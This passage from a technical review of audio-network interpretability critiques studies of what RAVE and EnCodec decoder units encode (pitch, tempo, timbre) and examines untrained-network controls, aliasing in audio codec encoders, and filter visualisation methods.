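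The models that Baevski and colleagues trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech are the better starting point because they normalize only the output of the first convolutional layer. A researcher using the larger version could average the channels just before each normalization.

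## Music decoders tested against chance

Channels that are out of step cancel out when averaged. Measuring each channel separately and averaging only the results avoids this. McCallum and Grierson (2026) used this method in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* to study RAVE, a network that generates music in real time. They correlated about 10,000 channels per network with the pitch, tempo and timbre of test sounds, and used shuffled data to find out how large a correlation can arise by chance.

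### How RAVE learns

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a recording into a short series of latent variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the recording from them. Training needs no labels because the recording itself is the target. RAVE, which Caillon and Esling (2021), in *RAVE*, designed to run faster than real time on a laptop, is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives a range of likely values for each latent variable, and the decoder receives a random value from that range. The first stage of training minimises

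$$S(x,\hat{x}) + \beta\,D_{KL}$$

where $S$ compares the spectrograms of the recording $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at several time resolutions. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's ranges depart from a fixed bell curve that is the same for every sound, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. A latent variable that holds no information about the recording can match the bell curve exactly, so the penalty pushes the encoder to use few variables.

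In the second stage, Caillon and Esling freeze the encoder and train the decoder against a discriminator, as in a GAN. They still penalise differences between its output and the recording, so RAVE's decoder always has a particular sound to match, unlike WaveGAN's generator. Listeners rated RAVE's reconstructions of string music 3.01 out of 5 and the original recordings 4.21.

RAVE splits the sound into 16 frequency bands, so its decoder produces 16 short series instead of one long one. In McCallum and Grierson's models, four upsampling steps lengthen the series by factors of 2, 4, 4 and 4. If these models also use 16 bands, then for a sound with 44,100 samples per second, the series lengthen from about 21.5 to about 2,756 time points per second, and the Nyquist limit rises from about 11 Hz to 1,378 Hz. A tempo of 120 beats per minute is 2 Hz, so every layer can represent it as an oscillation.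 A 440 Hz tone can appear as an oscillation only after the last upsampling step, so earlier layers have to represent it by how active particular channels are.

### Three models and four sets of sounds

McCallum and Grierson trained three RAVE models with the same architecture, one on 740 string samples, one on 759 drum samples and one on 486 vocal recordings of a single pop singer. They then tested how each model reconstructed all three kinds of music. A fourth test set contained artificial sounds: sine tones from 80 to 800 Hz and trains of pulses at 60 to 180 beats per minute.

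Besides pitch and tempo, McCallum and Grierson measured the spectral centroid and the spectral bandwidth. The centroid is the average of a sound's frequencies, weighted by their strength, and listeners hear a high centroid as brightness. The bandwidth is how widely the energy spreads around the centroid. For example, a sound with two equally strong components at 200 and 600 Hz has a centroid of 400 Hz and a bandwidth of 200 Hz. They left out pitch for the drum recordings and the two spectral features for the artificial sounds. For each remaining combination of model, sounds and feature, they used 500 sounds chosen to cover the feature's range.

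The decoder has 28 convolutions in 21 modules. McCallum and Grierson recorded the output of each convolution after its nonlinear function and treated every channel as one unit.

### One value per unit and sound

A channel near the end of the decoder produces about 11,000 values for a four-second clip, but a correlation with the clip's tempo needs a single value. McCallum and Grierson do not say how they reduce the series to one value. The number of units they report for tempo implies that they do, because 121,472 units is about 10,100 for each of the 12 pairs of model and sound set, and counting every time point separately would give far more. The average over time is a common choice, but the maximum or the variance would also fit their description.

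The choice of statistic matters most for tempo. Suppose a channel is 1 during each pulse and 0 otherwise. A four-second train has four pulses at 60 beats per minute and twelve at 180, so the channel's average over time triples. That average would correlate perfectly with tempo even though the channel only detects pulses. The channel's maximum would be 1 at every tempo, so it would not correlate with tempo.

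*Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) gives some evidence that averages over time preserve tempo in practice. In a network that generates music step by step, classifiers based on the average over all steps outperformed those based on the last step, especially for tempo, scales and chord progressions.

### A permutation test

McCallum and Grierson used Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, which replaces each value with its rank. It is 1 whenever a unit's activation always rises with the feature, even if it does not rise in a straight line. For $n$ sounds without ties,

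$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a sound's two ranks. Suppose four sounds have tempos of 60, 90, 120 and 150, and a unit's activations are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. The activations rank 1, 3, 2, 4, so $\sum d^2$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8.

To see whether 0.8 is unusual, one can assign the four tempos to the sounds in every possible order and recalculate $\rho$ each time:

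| Size of ρ, ignoring its sign | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders out of 24 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Eight of the 24 orders give 0.8 or more, so a correlation of this size is no evidence that the unit follows tempo.

With 500 sounds there are too many orders to try, so McCallum and Grierson shuffled the values of each feature 500 times at random. The 95th percentile of the shuffled correlations was about 0.088, which agrees with the theoretical value of $1.96/\sqrt{499}$. They used this threshold for one of two measures:

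$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|\rho_i| \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{units with } |\rho_i| > p_{95}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units and $p_{95}$ is the threshold. If units had no relation to the feature, prevalence would be about 5% on average. Strength and prevalence can differ widely. If ten units all correlate at 0.2, the strength is 0.2 and the prevalence is 100%. If two units correlate at 0.9 and the other eight at 0.025, the strength is still 0.2 but the prevalence is 20%.

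A third measure is how well a probe can predict the feature from all units in a layer together. McCallum and Grierson trained one linear probe and one with two hidden layers, and tested both on sounds left out of training. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Shuffling single clips is valid only if the clips are independent. McCallum and Grierson tried to vary their sources, but they probably took several clips from some recordings to cover all tempos evenly. Clips from one song share a tempo, a voice and a mix, so a unit that responds to the mix could seem to follow tempo. The probes have a similar weakness, because a random split can put clips from the same song into both training and test data. Keeping each recording's clips together would make both tests stricter.

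### Artificial sounds and recorded music

The table gives averages over all models and layers. The multiples compare strength with the 95th percentile of shuffled correlations.

| Sounds | Feature | Strength | Multiple of chance | Prevalence | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sine tones | pitch | 0.45 | 5.1 | 82% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| pulse trains | tempo | 0.76 | 8.6 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
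| music | pitch | 0.20 | 2.2 | 56% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| music | tempo | 0.20 | 2.3 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| music | centroid | 0.31 | 3.5 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| music | bandwidth | 0.27 | 3.2 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Across the four features, the strength for music averages 0.25, or 2.8 times chance, and the nonlinear $R^2$ averages 0.56. The units are therefore related to the features well beyond chance, though a typical unit explains only 4–10% of the variance.

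McCallum and Grierson take the near-perfect linear probes for artificial sounds as a sign that RAVE has learned an almost linear scale for pitch and tempo. This is a strong conclusion to draw from sounds in which only one property changes. If one unit's response to pitch $p$ is $p^2$ and another's is $p^2+p$, neither is linear in $p$, but subtracting the first from the second gives exactly $p$. With hundreds of units, a linear probe can use many such combinations.

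They attribute the drop for tempo, from 0.76 to 0.20, to the irregular timing of real music, in which a listener has to infer the beat. Pulse counting could also explain the drop, because the number of pulses in an artificial train rises with tempo, whereas a slow drum pattern may contain more strokes than a fast one. Testing pulse trains with the same number of pulses at every tempo would help separate these explanations.

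The results for single models suggest that strength depends little on what a model has learned. Each cell in the following table gives strength first and then the nonlinear $R^2$.

| Recordings | Feature | Strings model | Drum model | Vocal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strings | pitch | 0.22 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.52 | 0.24 / 0.69 |
| strings | tempo | 0.15 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.45 | 0.16 / 0.54 |
| drums | tempo | 0.17 / 0.33 | 0.19 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
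| vocals | pitch | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.23 |
| vocals | tempo | 0.18 / 0.34 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.23 / 0.58 |

The model trained on a row's kind of music never has the highest strength in that row. For pitch, the drum model has the highest strength on strings, vocals and sine tones (0.49). The $R^2$ values correspond better to the training music, since the model trained on the same kind of music has the highest value in three of the five rows.

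McCallum and Grierson conclude that what the models learned carries over to unfamiliar music. However, much of the single-unit correlation might arise in any decoder with this architecture, even an untrained one. Shuffling the labels cannot distinguish these explanations, because it removes the relation between the units and the feature whether or not training produced it. Distinguishing them would require a decoder with random weights.

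### What one average per layer would miss

McCallum and Grierson's measures can detect pitch encoded as a pattern across channels. A unit whose activity falls as pitch rises counts as much towards strength and prevalence as one whose activity rises, whereas the two may cancel in a channel average. McCallum and Grierson report the correlations without their signs, so it is unclear how often RAVE's units respond in opposite directions. If nearly all units in a layer became more active as pitch rose, a channel average would preserve most of the relation between activity and pitch.

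Measuring each unit separately also shows how features overlap. In recorded music, 73% of units correlated above the threshold with at least three of the features, and 59% with both pitch and tempo. McCallum and Grierson conclude that RAVE spreads features over many shared units instead of having separate units for each one.

Neither strength nor prevalence shows whether units provide different information. For tempo in vocal recordings, the drum model has higher strength and higher prevalence (82% against 66%) than the vocal model, yet a probe predicts tempo much better from the vocal model. Many of the drum model's units may respond in nearly the same way, so that combining them adds little.

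The price of a single value per sound is that, unlike a channel average, it cannot show when anything happens within a clip.

### Middle and outer layers

To describe how encoding changes with depth, McCallum and Grierson fitted a curve to the 28 convolutions for each combination of model, music and feature:

$$\beta_0+\beta_1 d+\beta_2 d^2$$

where $d$ runs from 0 at the start of the decoder to 1 at the end. If $\beta_2$ is negative, the curve bulges upwards in the middle. The middle of the curve lies exactly $-\beta_2/4$ above the average of its two ends, so the coefficients are easy to convert into differences between layers.

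| Feature | β₂ for nonlinear R² | Middle compared with ends | β₂ for strength | Middle compared with ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pitch | −0.38 | +0.10 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| tempo | −0.65 | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| centroid | −0.29 | +0.07 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| bandwidth | −0.38 | +0.10 | 0.43 | −0.11 |

Probes predicted all four features best from the middle layers in every combination. Single units correlated most with pitch, centroid and bandwidth near the two ends of the decoder. McCallum and Grierson sometimes describe this single-unit pattern as a concentration towards the late layers. They suggest that the decoder spreads information over many units in the middle and gathers it in fewer units near the output. A positive $\beta_2$ doesn't establish a late-layer concentration, because it equally reflects high values in the early layers.

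The speech generators showed a simpler order, with the envelope in all layers and faster vibrations only in later ones. But that order concerned oscillations in the average across channels, whereas a single RAVE unit can follow pitch through its level alone.

Some of the peak in the middle may come from the probes. McCallum and Grierson's nonlinear probe grows with the number of channels in a layer, from 12 hidden units for 96 channels to 64 for 512 or more. Drawing the same number of channels at random from every layer would remove this difference. The decoder may also still have the information at a point where the score is low. Many of the convolutions sit beside a skip connection, which passes the layer's input on unchanged, and McCallum and Grierson recorded the convolutions' output before the two were added together.

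### Grouping units across layers

Besides grouping units by layer, McCallum and Grierson divided the decoder into early, middle and late sections and used K-means to sort the units in each section into six clusters. The algorithm grouped units whose activations rose and fell over the same sounds. A cluster could include units from several layers, and the method used no information about pitch or tempo.

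McCallum and Grierson then compared the best cluster in each section with the best single layer. Clusters gave reliably better results only for tempo, where strength rose from 0.233 to 0.257 and prevalence from 85% to 91%. The effect sizes for these gains, 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, measure how consistently clusters did better over the 27 comparisons, not how closely units followed tempo. Probes predicted tempo no better from clusters than from layers.

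McCallum and Grierson suggest that tempo benefits from combining layers because it extends over time, so layers that work at different time scales each hold part of it. If so, probes should also gain from the combination. But sorting units into clusters can produce the observed result on its own. Suppose each of two layers has one unit with a correlation of 0.5 and one with 0.1, so each layer has a strength of 0.3. A cluster of the two stronger units has a strength of 0.5, even if they are copies of each other. Clustering the units within each layer would show whether combining layers adds anything.

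### The comparison with EnCodec

McCallum and Grierson repeated the tests on 13 layers of EnCodec, Meta's audio codec. EnCodec has a decoder similar to RAVE's, but its latent representation consists of entries chosen from learned lists instead of continuous values. Cosme-Clifford measured aliasing in EnCodec's encoder, among others.

For artificial sounds, strength was 0.56 for pitch and 0.66 for tempo. For music it was 0.24 and 0.20, close to RAVE's values. Probes again did best in the middle layers for all four features. The main results therefore do not depend on the variational design.

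In EnCodec, the clusters did not improve strength or prevalence for tempo, but they raised prevalence for pitch, centroid and bandwidth by 3 to 6 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that combining layers helps with tempo in particular. Single-unit strength for pitch in music peaked in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern in RAVE, although this comparison used only two sets of recordings.

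### From correlation to cause

McCallum and Grierson acknowledge that a unit that correlates with pitch may be tracking something else that changes with it. If a unit correlates with brightness at 0.4, and brightness correlates with pitch at 0.5 in the test music, the unit will correlate with pitch at about 0.2 even if it doesn't respond to pitch itself, and 0.2 is the average strength they found for pitch in music. The same effect could account for part of the overlap between features. Correlating each unit with pitch among sounds of equal brightness would reduce the problem.

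Loudness is another candidate, because it was not among the four features. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), probes using features derived from EnCodec's latent representation identified which of 20 loudness levels a sound had with 56–63% accuracy. RAVE's decoder has a separate loudness output that multiplies the waveform.

To find out whether the decoder uses a unit to produce pitch or tempo, researchers have to change the unit. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, did this in a self-supervised audio transformer with 36,864 units. They found 22 units that responded selectively to both angry and happy speech, and set their outputs to zero. A classifier that used the model's output then recognised both emotions less accurately, while silencing 22 random units had smaller and more scattered effects. In a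 second test, they silenced 26 units that responded selectively to both classical music and jazz. This improved the classification of country and pop, an effect that was not predictable from the units' selectivity alone.

*Brave* (Manz and Grierson, 2025) describes an instrument that lets musicians change RAVE's weights by ear, using knobs that scale or shift all the weights of a chosen layer. Six people tried it. One reported that a certain shift in layer 17 consistently changed the rhythm, and another found that moving the weights sideways affected rhythm more than timbre. These are informal impressions, without measurements or a comparison with other changes of the same size.

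A decoder allows a more exact test because it outputs sound. One could scale the units in a tempo cluster up or down while the decoder reconstructs a drum loop, then measure the tempo, pitch and brightness of the result. Random groups of the same number of units from the same layers would serve as the control. If the cluster changed only the loudness of the drum strokes, its correlation with tempo would probably reflect how many strokes a clip contains.

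## What filter size and downsampling produce before any learning

A network with random weights also turns sound into feature maps that a researcher can average over channels. If this average already rises with every burst of noise and every vibration of the voice, the same peaks in a trained network are not evidence of learning.

### Random filters follow loudness

For the layer nearest the sound in a discriminator or classifier, a short calculation gives the untrained average. Suppose each filter's 25 weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and the layer's constants are zero. The filter's response to a window of 25 samples, $x$, then also follows a bell curve with mean 0. Its standard deviation is $s\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the L2 norm of the window. After ReLU, the expected value is

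$$\frac{s\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,s\lVert x\rVert$$

The average over many untrained filters therefore follows the square root of the sound's local energy. Each window lasts only 1.6 milliseconds, and a voice with an F0 of 120 Hz vibrates once every 8.3 milliseconds, so the average can rise and fall with each vibration. Without training, the average would show the envelope, the silence of a closure and the F0 of many voices.

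With leaky ReLU, the expected value is $1-a$ times its value with ReLU, where $a$ is the slope for negative values. For a slope of 0.2, the factor is 0.8.

A real layer has a limited number of filters, so its average across channels deviates from the expected value. After ReLU, one channel's output has a standard deviation of about 1.46 times its mean. Averaging 64 independent channels divides that by eight, leaving an error of about 18% of the mean. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.2 raises the error to about 25%, because the negative values lower the mean and add variation.

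These errors make the average depart from loudness only when the waveform changes shape, for example from an [s] to a vowel. If a sound gets louder and its waveform keeps the same shape, every channel grows by the same factor, so the error stays the same percentage and the average follows loudness exactly.

Beguš and Zhou observed that the first layers of their Q-network follow the sound closely and that later layers are more abstract. Conv1 would also follow the sound if its filters were random. They found that the [s] of "ask" and the [ʃ] of "wash" differ in shape in Conv1, but this could come from how the loudness of each fricative rises and falls rather than from learning. A difference between two sounds of equal local energy would be stronger evidence of learning if it had the same direction in several trained networks, because its direction would vary at random in untrained copies.

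In the generator's last layer, each sample of sound is a weighted sum of nearby Conv4 values. If the weights are random, the typical size of the sample is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squares of those values. The sound is then louder where Conv4 is more active, which could account for part of the intensity correlations in the trained generators. Randomising only the last layer of a trained generator and measuring the correlation again would test this.

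Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2023), in *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio*, proved a related result for the total energy of the filter outputs over a whole sound, before any nonlinear function. For $J$ random filters with $T$ weights each, the energy has the mean and variance

$$JTs^2\lVert x\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2Js^4\sum_{\tau=-T}^{T}(T-|\tau|)\,R(\tau)^2$$

where $x$ is now the whole sound and $R(\tau)$ measures how well the sound matches a copy of itself shifted by $\tau$ samples. A periodic sound matches its shifted copies well, so its output energy varies more from one random network to the next. For 64 filters of 25 weights, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5% of the mean for a single click and 17.7% for a constant signal, the two extremes.

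Haider and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 1,000 sets of random filters. The energy varied least for a snare drum, more for speech and most for a flute. A single untrained copy is therefore a poor control for vowels, and averaging over several is better.

### Why deeper layers are harder to predict

In the second layer, Conv2, the calculation applies to the first layer's 64 feature maps. Before training, Conv2's average follows the strength of those maps and only indirectly the sound. Every Conv2 channel receives the same maps, so errors in them affect every channel, and adding channels does not average the errors out.

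Each value also depends on a longer window as the layers get deeper, from 121 samples (7.6 milliseconds) in Conv2 to 505 (32 milliseconds) in Conv3. The separate vibrations of most voices are largely indistinguishable in local energy measured over windows this long.

ReLU also makes the outputs for different sounds more similar, because it sets negative values to zero. Two unrelated windows have a cosine similarity of about 0 at the input. After one wide random layer, the similarity is about 0.32 with ReLU, or 0.2 with leaky ReLU with a negative slope of 0.2. For deep layers, running untrained networks is simpler than calculating their averages.

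### Experiments with untrained networks

Beguš and Zhou report no such control in either of their papers on channel averages, nor do Beguš and colleagues in the brain stem comparison or McCallum and Grierson in their study of music decoders.

Other researchers have used untrained networks on sound, mostly to classify recordings. In *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification*, Pons and Serra (2018) passed recordings through convolutional networks with random weights, averaged each feature map over time, and trained a separate classifier on the averages. For each task, the table compares the best untrained network with the same kind of classifier using MFCCs (a standard summary of the spectrum) and with a trained network from earlier work.

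| Task | Untrained network | MFCCs | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 music genres | 59.7% | 53.4% | 82.1% |
| 13 ballroom rhythms | 89.8% | 63.3% | 93.7% |
| 10 city sounds | 70.7% | 65.5% | 73% |

The comparison with MFCCs favors the untrained networks, which supplied about 3,500 averages per recording against 120 numbers for the MFCCs. All three winning networks also received spectrograms, in which the frequencies are already separated. Even so, the winning network for ballroom rhythms identified most of them with random filters, and it worked only from an energy envelope, a curve of loudness over time made by averaging the spectrogram over frequency.

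Pons and Serra also found that batch normalization can inflate accuracy in such a control. Accuracy was highest when each batch contained songs of a single genre, because the shared scaling carried information about the genre. They therefore left batch normalization out.

*A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features* (2021) compares trained and untrained networks layer by layer on music. Every untrained layer classified well above chance, and training improved only the later layers. If speech networks behave the same way, being able to read a property from an early layer is weak evidence of learning.

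Untrained networks can also resemble the brain to some degree. Millet and King (2021), in *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*, compared brain activity with an untrained network and with networks trained on general sounds or on speech. They concluded that the brain combines general and speech-specific representations with biases like those of an untrained network. Both architecture and training may therefore contribute to a similarity between a trained layer and the brain stem.

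Selective units depend much more on training. In *Look, Listen and Learn*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) trained a pair of networks without labels to judge whether a sound and a video frame belong together. The trained audio network had units that strongly preferred a single action class for 11 of the 34 classes, compared with one class in an untrained network. With a lower threshold for preference, the counts were 20 and 3. Similarly, in the study of amplitude modulation by Koumura and colleagues, only the trained network's channels preferred particular rates.

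A classifier can combine hundreds of unselective channels, which may be why random networks do well when tested with a classifier but badly when their channels are tested individually. A channel average also combines channels, but it weights them equally, so in a first layer it is likely to track loudness whether or not the network has been trained.

### Frequencies that fold together

Aliasing makes a fast oscillation look slower after downsampling, and it is predictable in detail without knowing the weights. In a layer with 150 time points per second, a 160 Hz wave completes one full cycle plus a fifteenth of another between time points. Only the extra fifteenth shows up in the layer's output, so the wave looks like a 10 Hz wave.

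Cosme-Clifford extended this to sounds with several frequencies, using the last layer of the encoders in EnCodec, DAC and Stable Audio. The rule is to divide each frequency by the layer's sampling rate and keep the remainder. Frequencies with the same remainder fall into one class, and $q$ classes allow at most $q$ distinguishable components. For $n$ components, the predicted collapse rate is

$$\frac{n-q}{n}$$

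In EnCodec, whose last layer has 150 points per second, a change of 1 Hz in the fundamental can decide whether harmonics collapse:

| Harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder, fundamental of 100 Hz | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Remainder, fundamental of 101 Hz | 101 | 52 | 3 | 104 | 55 | 6 |

The first sound's six harmonics fall into three classes, a collapse rate of 50%, while all six harmonics of the second sound remain distinct. If the fundamental divided by the sampling rate equals a fraction $p/r$ in lowest terms, the harmonics can form at most $r$ classes. For the first sound, 100/150 is 2/3, so even 20 harmonics would fall into only three classes.

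This count is too high, because a 100 Hz wave sampled 150 times a second has the same rhythm as a 50 Hz wave. A single channel would therefore show only two rhythms for the first sound, one at 50 Hz and one constant.

To test the prediction, Cosme-Clifford passed 643 artificial sounds through each encoder and looked for peaks in the frequency content of each channel.

| Encoder | Points per second | Predicted collapse | Observed collapse | Correlation across sounds | Energy at predicted frequencies |
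|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 150 | 31.1% | 34.9% | 0.990 | 64% |
| DAC | 86.1 | 28.0% | 31.2% | 0.991 | 58% |
| Stable Audio | 21.5 | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.989 | 45% |

The close agreement is good evidence that these encoders do not learn to filter out high frequencies before downsampling. However, much of the energy was outside the predicted frequencies, which Cosme-Clifford attributes to the nonlinear functions.

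The average collapse rates depend heavily on the choice of sounds. Of the 643 sounds, 343 combine a pitch at one of 49 simple fractions of the sampling rate with one of seven numbers of harmonics, and these are the most likely to collapse. The pitch of a voice changes continuously and rarely stays on such a fraction, so the rate for speech could be much lower. Cosme-Clifford found more collapse at sampling rates of 16, 24 and 48 kHz than at 22.05 and 44.1 kHz, whose factors produce fewer coincidences.

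Frequencies that collapse together under downsampling may still activate different channels. McCallum and Grierson's results give some support for this. Their linear probes on the decoder of another version of EnCodec predicted the pitch of sine tones with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The decoder receives only what the encoder passes on, so the pitch of a single tone survives downsampling. The tones were played one at a time, so this result doesn't show whether two colliding tones remain separable.

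### How finely a filter can separate frequencies

Even frequencies that downsampling does not merge may be hard to separate if each channel responds to a wide range. A filter can tell two tones apart by frequency only if it covers enough sound for one tone to complete about one more cycle than the other. A filter covering $T$ seconds can therefore separate tones that are at least about $1/T$ hertz apart.

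Cosme-Clifford measured each channel's response to 300 sine tones and recorded its bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the response stays above half its peak power. The analysis included only channels with a single clear peak. The narrowest filters had bandwidths of 14.2 Hz in EnCodec, 8.3 Hz in DAC and 1.5 Hz in Stable Audio, which Cosme-Clifford reports as 10, 35 and 31 times the limit. A simulation that used only filter lengths, spacings and strides predicted all three bandwidths to within 2 Hz.

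The published limits are hard to reconcile with the encoders' design. DAC's bandwidth of 8.3 Hz is given as 35 times the limit, which implies a limit of 0.24 Hz. A limit that low would require about four seconds of sound, but by the layer sizes that Cosme-Clifford lists, one value at the end of DAC's encoder depends on only 7,978 samples, or 0.18 seconds. The table compares the measured bandwidths with limits calculated from the layer sizes.

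| Encoder | Sound behind one value | Limit, 1/T | Narrowest filter | Narrowest after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 0.06 s | 17.7 Hz | 14.2 Hz | 6.9 Hz |
| DAC | 0.18 s | 5.5 Hz | 8.3 Hz | 4.6 Hz |
| Stable Audio | 0.72 s | 1.4 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 2.1 Hz |

By this calculation, the best filters come close to the finest separation possible, which would also explain why the simulation succeeded without the learned weights. EnCodec's filters can fall below this limit because the limit is approximate and because the encoder also has a recurrent layer, which carries information over longer stretches. The architecture seems to set the bandwidth, but there is little sign that the encoders leave most of their resolution unused.

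The test tones also went no higher than half the last layer's sampling rate (75 Hz for EnCodec and 11 Hz for Stable Audio). The measurements therefore do not show how well the channels separate 200 Hz from 300 Hz, which would matter more for speech.

### A repair without retraining

Cosme-Clifford's proposed repair, Gabor Latent Refactorization, leaves the encoder unchanged. It passes each channel of the last layer through a fixed set of Gabor filters, short sine waves that fade in and out, each at a different frequency. A linear map, fitted on 1,000 artificial harmonic sounds, then reconstructs the original channels with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98. The method cannot separate frequencies that have already collapsed to the same rhythm.

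Cosme-Clifford reports that the repair brings bandwidths down from 10–35 times the limit to 1.5–3 times. Most of this drop comes from measuring against a different limit, which depends on the length of the Gabor filters instead of the encoder. In hertz, the narrowest bandwidth roughly halved in EnCodec and DAC but grew in Stable Audio. The improvement in DAC is plausible because its Gabor filters cover 41 time points, nearly half a second, which is more sound than the encoder uses to compute one value.

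In a further test on DAC, Cosme-Clifford compared chords that differed in one tone. A comparison succeeded if energy fell at the old tone's frequency and rose at the new one's. All 200 comparisons succeeded with the Gabor filters, and 60 (30%) succeeded with the five original channels that responded most strongly to each tone. Cosme-Clifford describes the 30% rate as below a chance level of 50%, but because success required both changes, chance would be 25% if they were independent.

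The test shows that the Gabor filters make a change of tone easier to locate. It is weaker evidence that they can be used to control the sound, because both chords passed through the encoder and the energies were read from its output. Testing control would require changing a single Gabor output, reconstructing the channels and measuring the pitch of the decoded sound.

### The F0 that Beguš and Zhou did find

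Beguš and Zhou found fundamental frequency (F0) in the generator's layers close to the sound, with correlations of up to 0.85. Cosme-Clifford nevertheless lists their paper on the generator among studies that rarely recover frequency structure from learned representations.

The two studies examined layers with very different sampling rates. The generator's Conv4 has 4,000 time points per second, whereas the encoders' last layers have 21.5 to 150. The copying network's Conv1, with 62.5 points per second, is a fairer match, and its correlation for F0 was close to zero, so the two studies' results agree at similar sampling rates.

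A generator also differs in that it lengthens its series, which creates extra copies of frequencies instead of folding them together. Beguš and Zhou suggest that adding layers with sampling rates high enough to carry formants might improve the generator, but they did not test this. For encoders, Cosme-Clifford advises choosing strides and sampling rates that avoid collisions.

As with wav2vec 2.0, aliasing is a concern for the discriminator and Q-network. Their Conv3 has 250 points per second, so a steady voice at 240 Hz can produce a 10 Hz wave in that layer that looks like a change in loudness. This can happen with trained or random weights, because each value depends only on where in the vocal cycle its window starts.

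## Filter visualisation, activation maximisation and other methods

A trained filter has the same weights for every input, so researchers can inspect it without running the network. Filter visualisation means plotting those weights. In an image network, a first-layer filter is itself a small picture, perhaps of an edge or a patch of colour. In a network that works on raw sound, it is a short waveform. Waveforms are hard to interpret by eye, so researchers usually calculate the frequency response, the factor by which the filter strengthens or weakens a tone of frequency $f$:

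$$|F(f)| = \left|\sum_{k} w[k]\,e^{-2\pi i f k/f_s}\right|$$

Here $w[k]$ are the weights and $f_s$ is the sampling rate. At 16 kHz, a filter with the two weights [1, −1] has a response of 0.04 at 100 Hz and 2 at 8,000 Hz, so it almost removes the F0 of a low voice but passes much of the noise of an [s]. The filter [1, 1] passes low frequencies and weakens high ones.

### Filters for raw speech

The early work on raw speech used networks trained with labels. Yadav (2022), in *Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification*, reviews it. In SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio introduced in 2018 to recognise speakers, each first-layer filter has only two learned values, a lower cut-off $f_1$ and an upper cut-off $f_2$. The filter passes the frequencies between them. With both cut-offs expressed as fractions of the sampling rate, the weight $n$ samples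 from the centre is

$$w[n] = \frac{\sin(2\pi f_2 n)-\sin(2\pi f_1 n)}{\pi n}$$

Every SincNet filter selects a frequency band by design. Training can only move, widen or narrow that band, so the trained layer amounts to a list of frequency ranges. SincNet therefore cannot show whether an unrestricted network would learn such filters, but Golik and colleagues found in 2015 that most first-layer filters in their unrestricted speech recogniser had become narrow band filters.

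Muckenhirn and colleagues (2018) summarised a whole first layer of $n$ unrestricted filters by adding up their frequency responses:

$$F_{\text{cum}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{F_k}{\lVert F_k\rVert}$$

Dividing by $\lVert F_k\rVert$ stops filters with large weights from dominating the sum, a correction the channel average lacks. According to Yadav, this sum showed that the filters captured F0 and formants, as well as information above 2,000 Hz. It shows which frequencies the layer passes on, but not when they occur or whether later layers use them.

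This method would reveal less about WaveGAN's discriminator, whose first-layer filters cover only 1.6 milliseconds. Filters that short cannot separate frequencies less than roughly 640 Hz apart, so they cannot isolate F0. In WaveGAN's generator, the easiest filters to interpret are in the last layer. Each is a 25-sample waveform, and the layer scales copies of it by the values in Conv4 and adds them to the sound.

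### Filters learned from unlabelled video

Gao, Jayaraman and Grauman (2016), in *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos*, trained an image network on a million pairs of image regions from 25,000 YouTube videos. The two regions in a pair, $R_1$ and $R_2$, came from nearly the same place in frames one second apart, so they usually showed the same object. A third region, $R^-$, came from another video. Training reduced

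$$\max\{0,\;D(R_1,R_2)-D(R_1,R^-)+0.5\}$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance between the network's outputs for two regions. The loss reaches zero once the unrelated region is at least 0.5 further away than the matching one.

Gao and colleagues plotted their network's first-layer filters and found them much more distinctive than those of three comparison networks trained on whole frames, random squares or tracked patches. They took this as a sign of better features. The network's features also worked better for classification, but the differences were modest. A classifier using them was 46% accurate on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images, compared with 40–42% for the three alternatives and 30% for random weights. The filter plots would not have shown how large this gain was or which objects the network could distinguish.

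### Why deeper filters are hard to interpret

A deeper filter has separate weights for every channel it receives. In WaveGAN's discriminator, each Conv2 filter has 1,600 weights and each Conv5 filter has 12,800. The order of the channels is arbitrary, so a plot of these weights has no natural layout. Interpreting a weight also requires already knowing what its channel represents.

No single frequency response can describe the combined filters of successive layers when ReLU is applied between them. Without a nonlinear function, one could multiply the filters' frequency responses to get the response of the whole chain. But ReLU adds new frequencies to a pure tone, and it makes the effect of one tone depend on which others are present.

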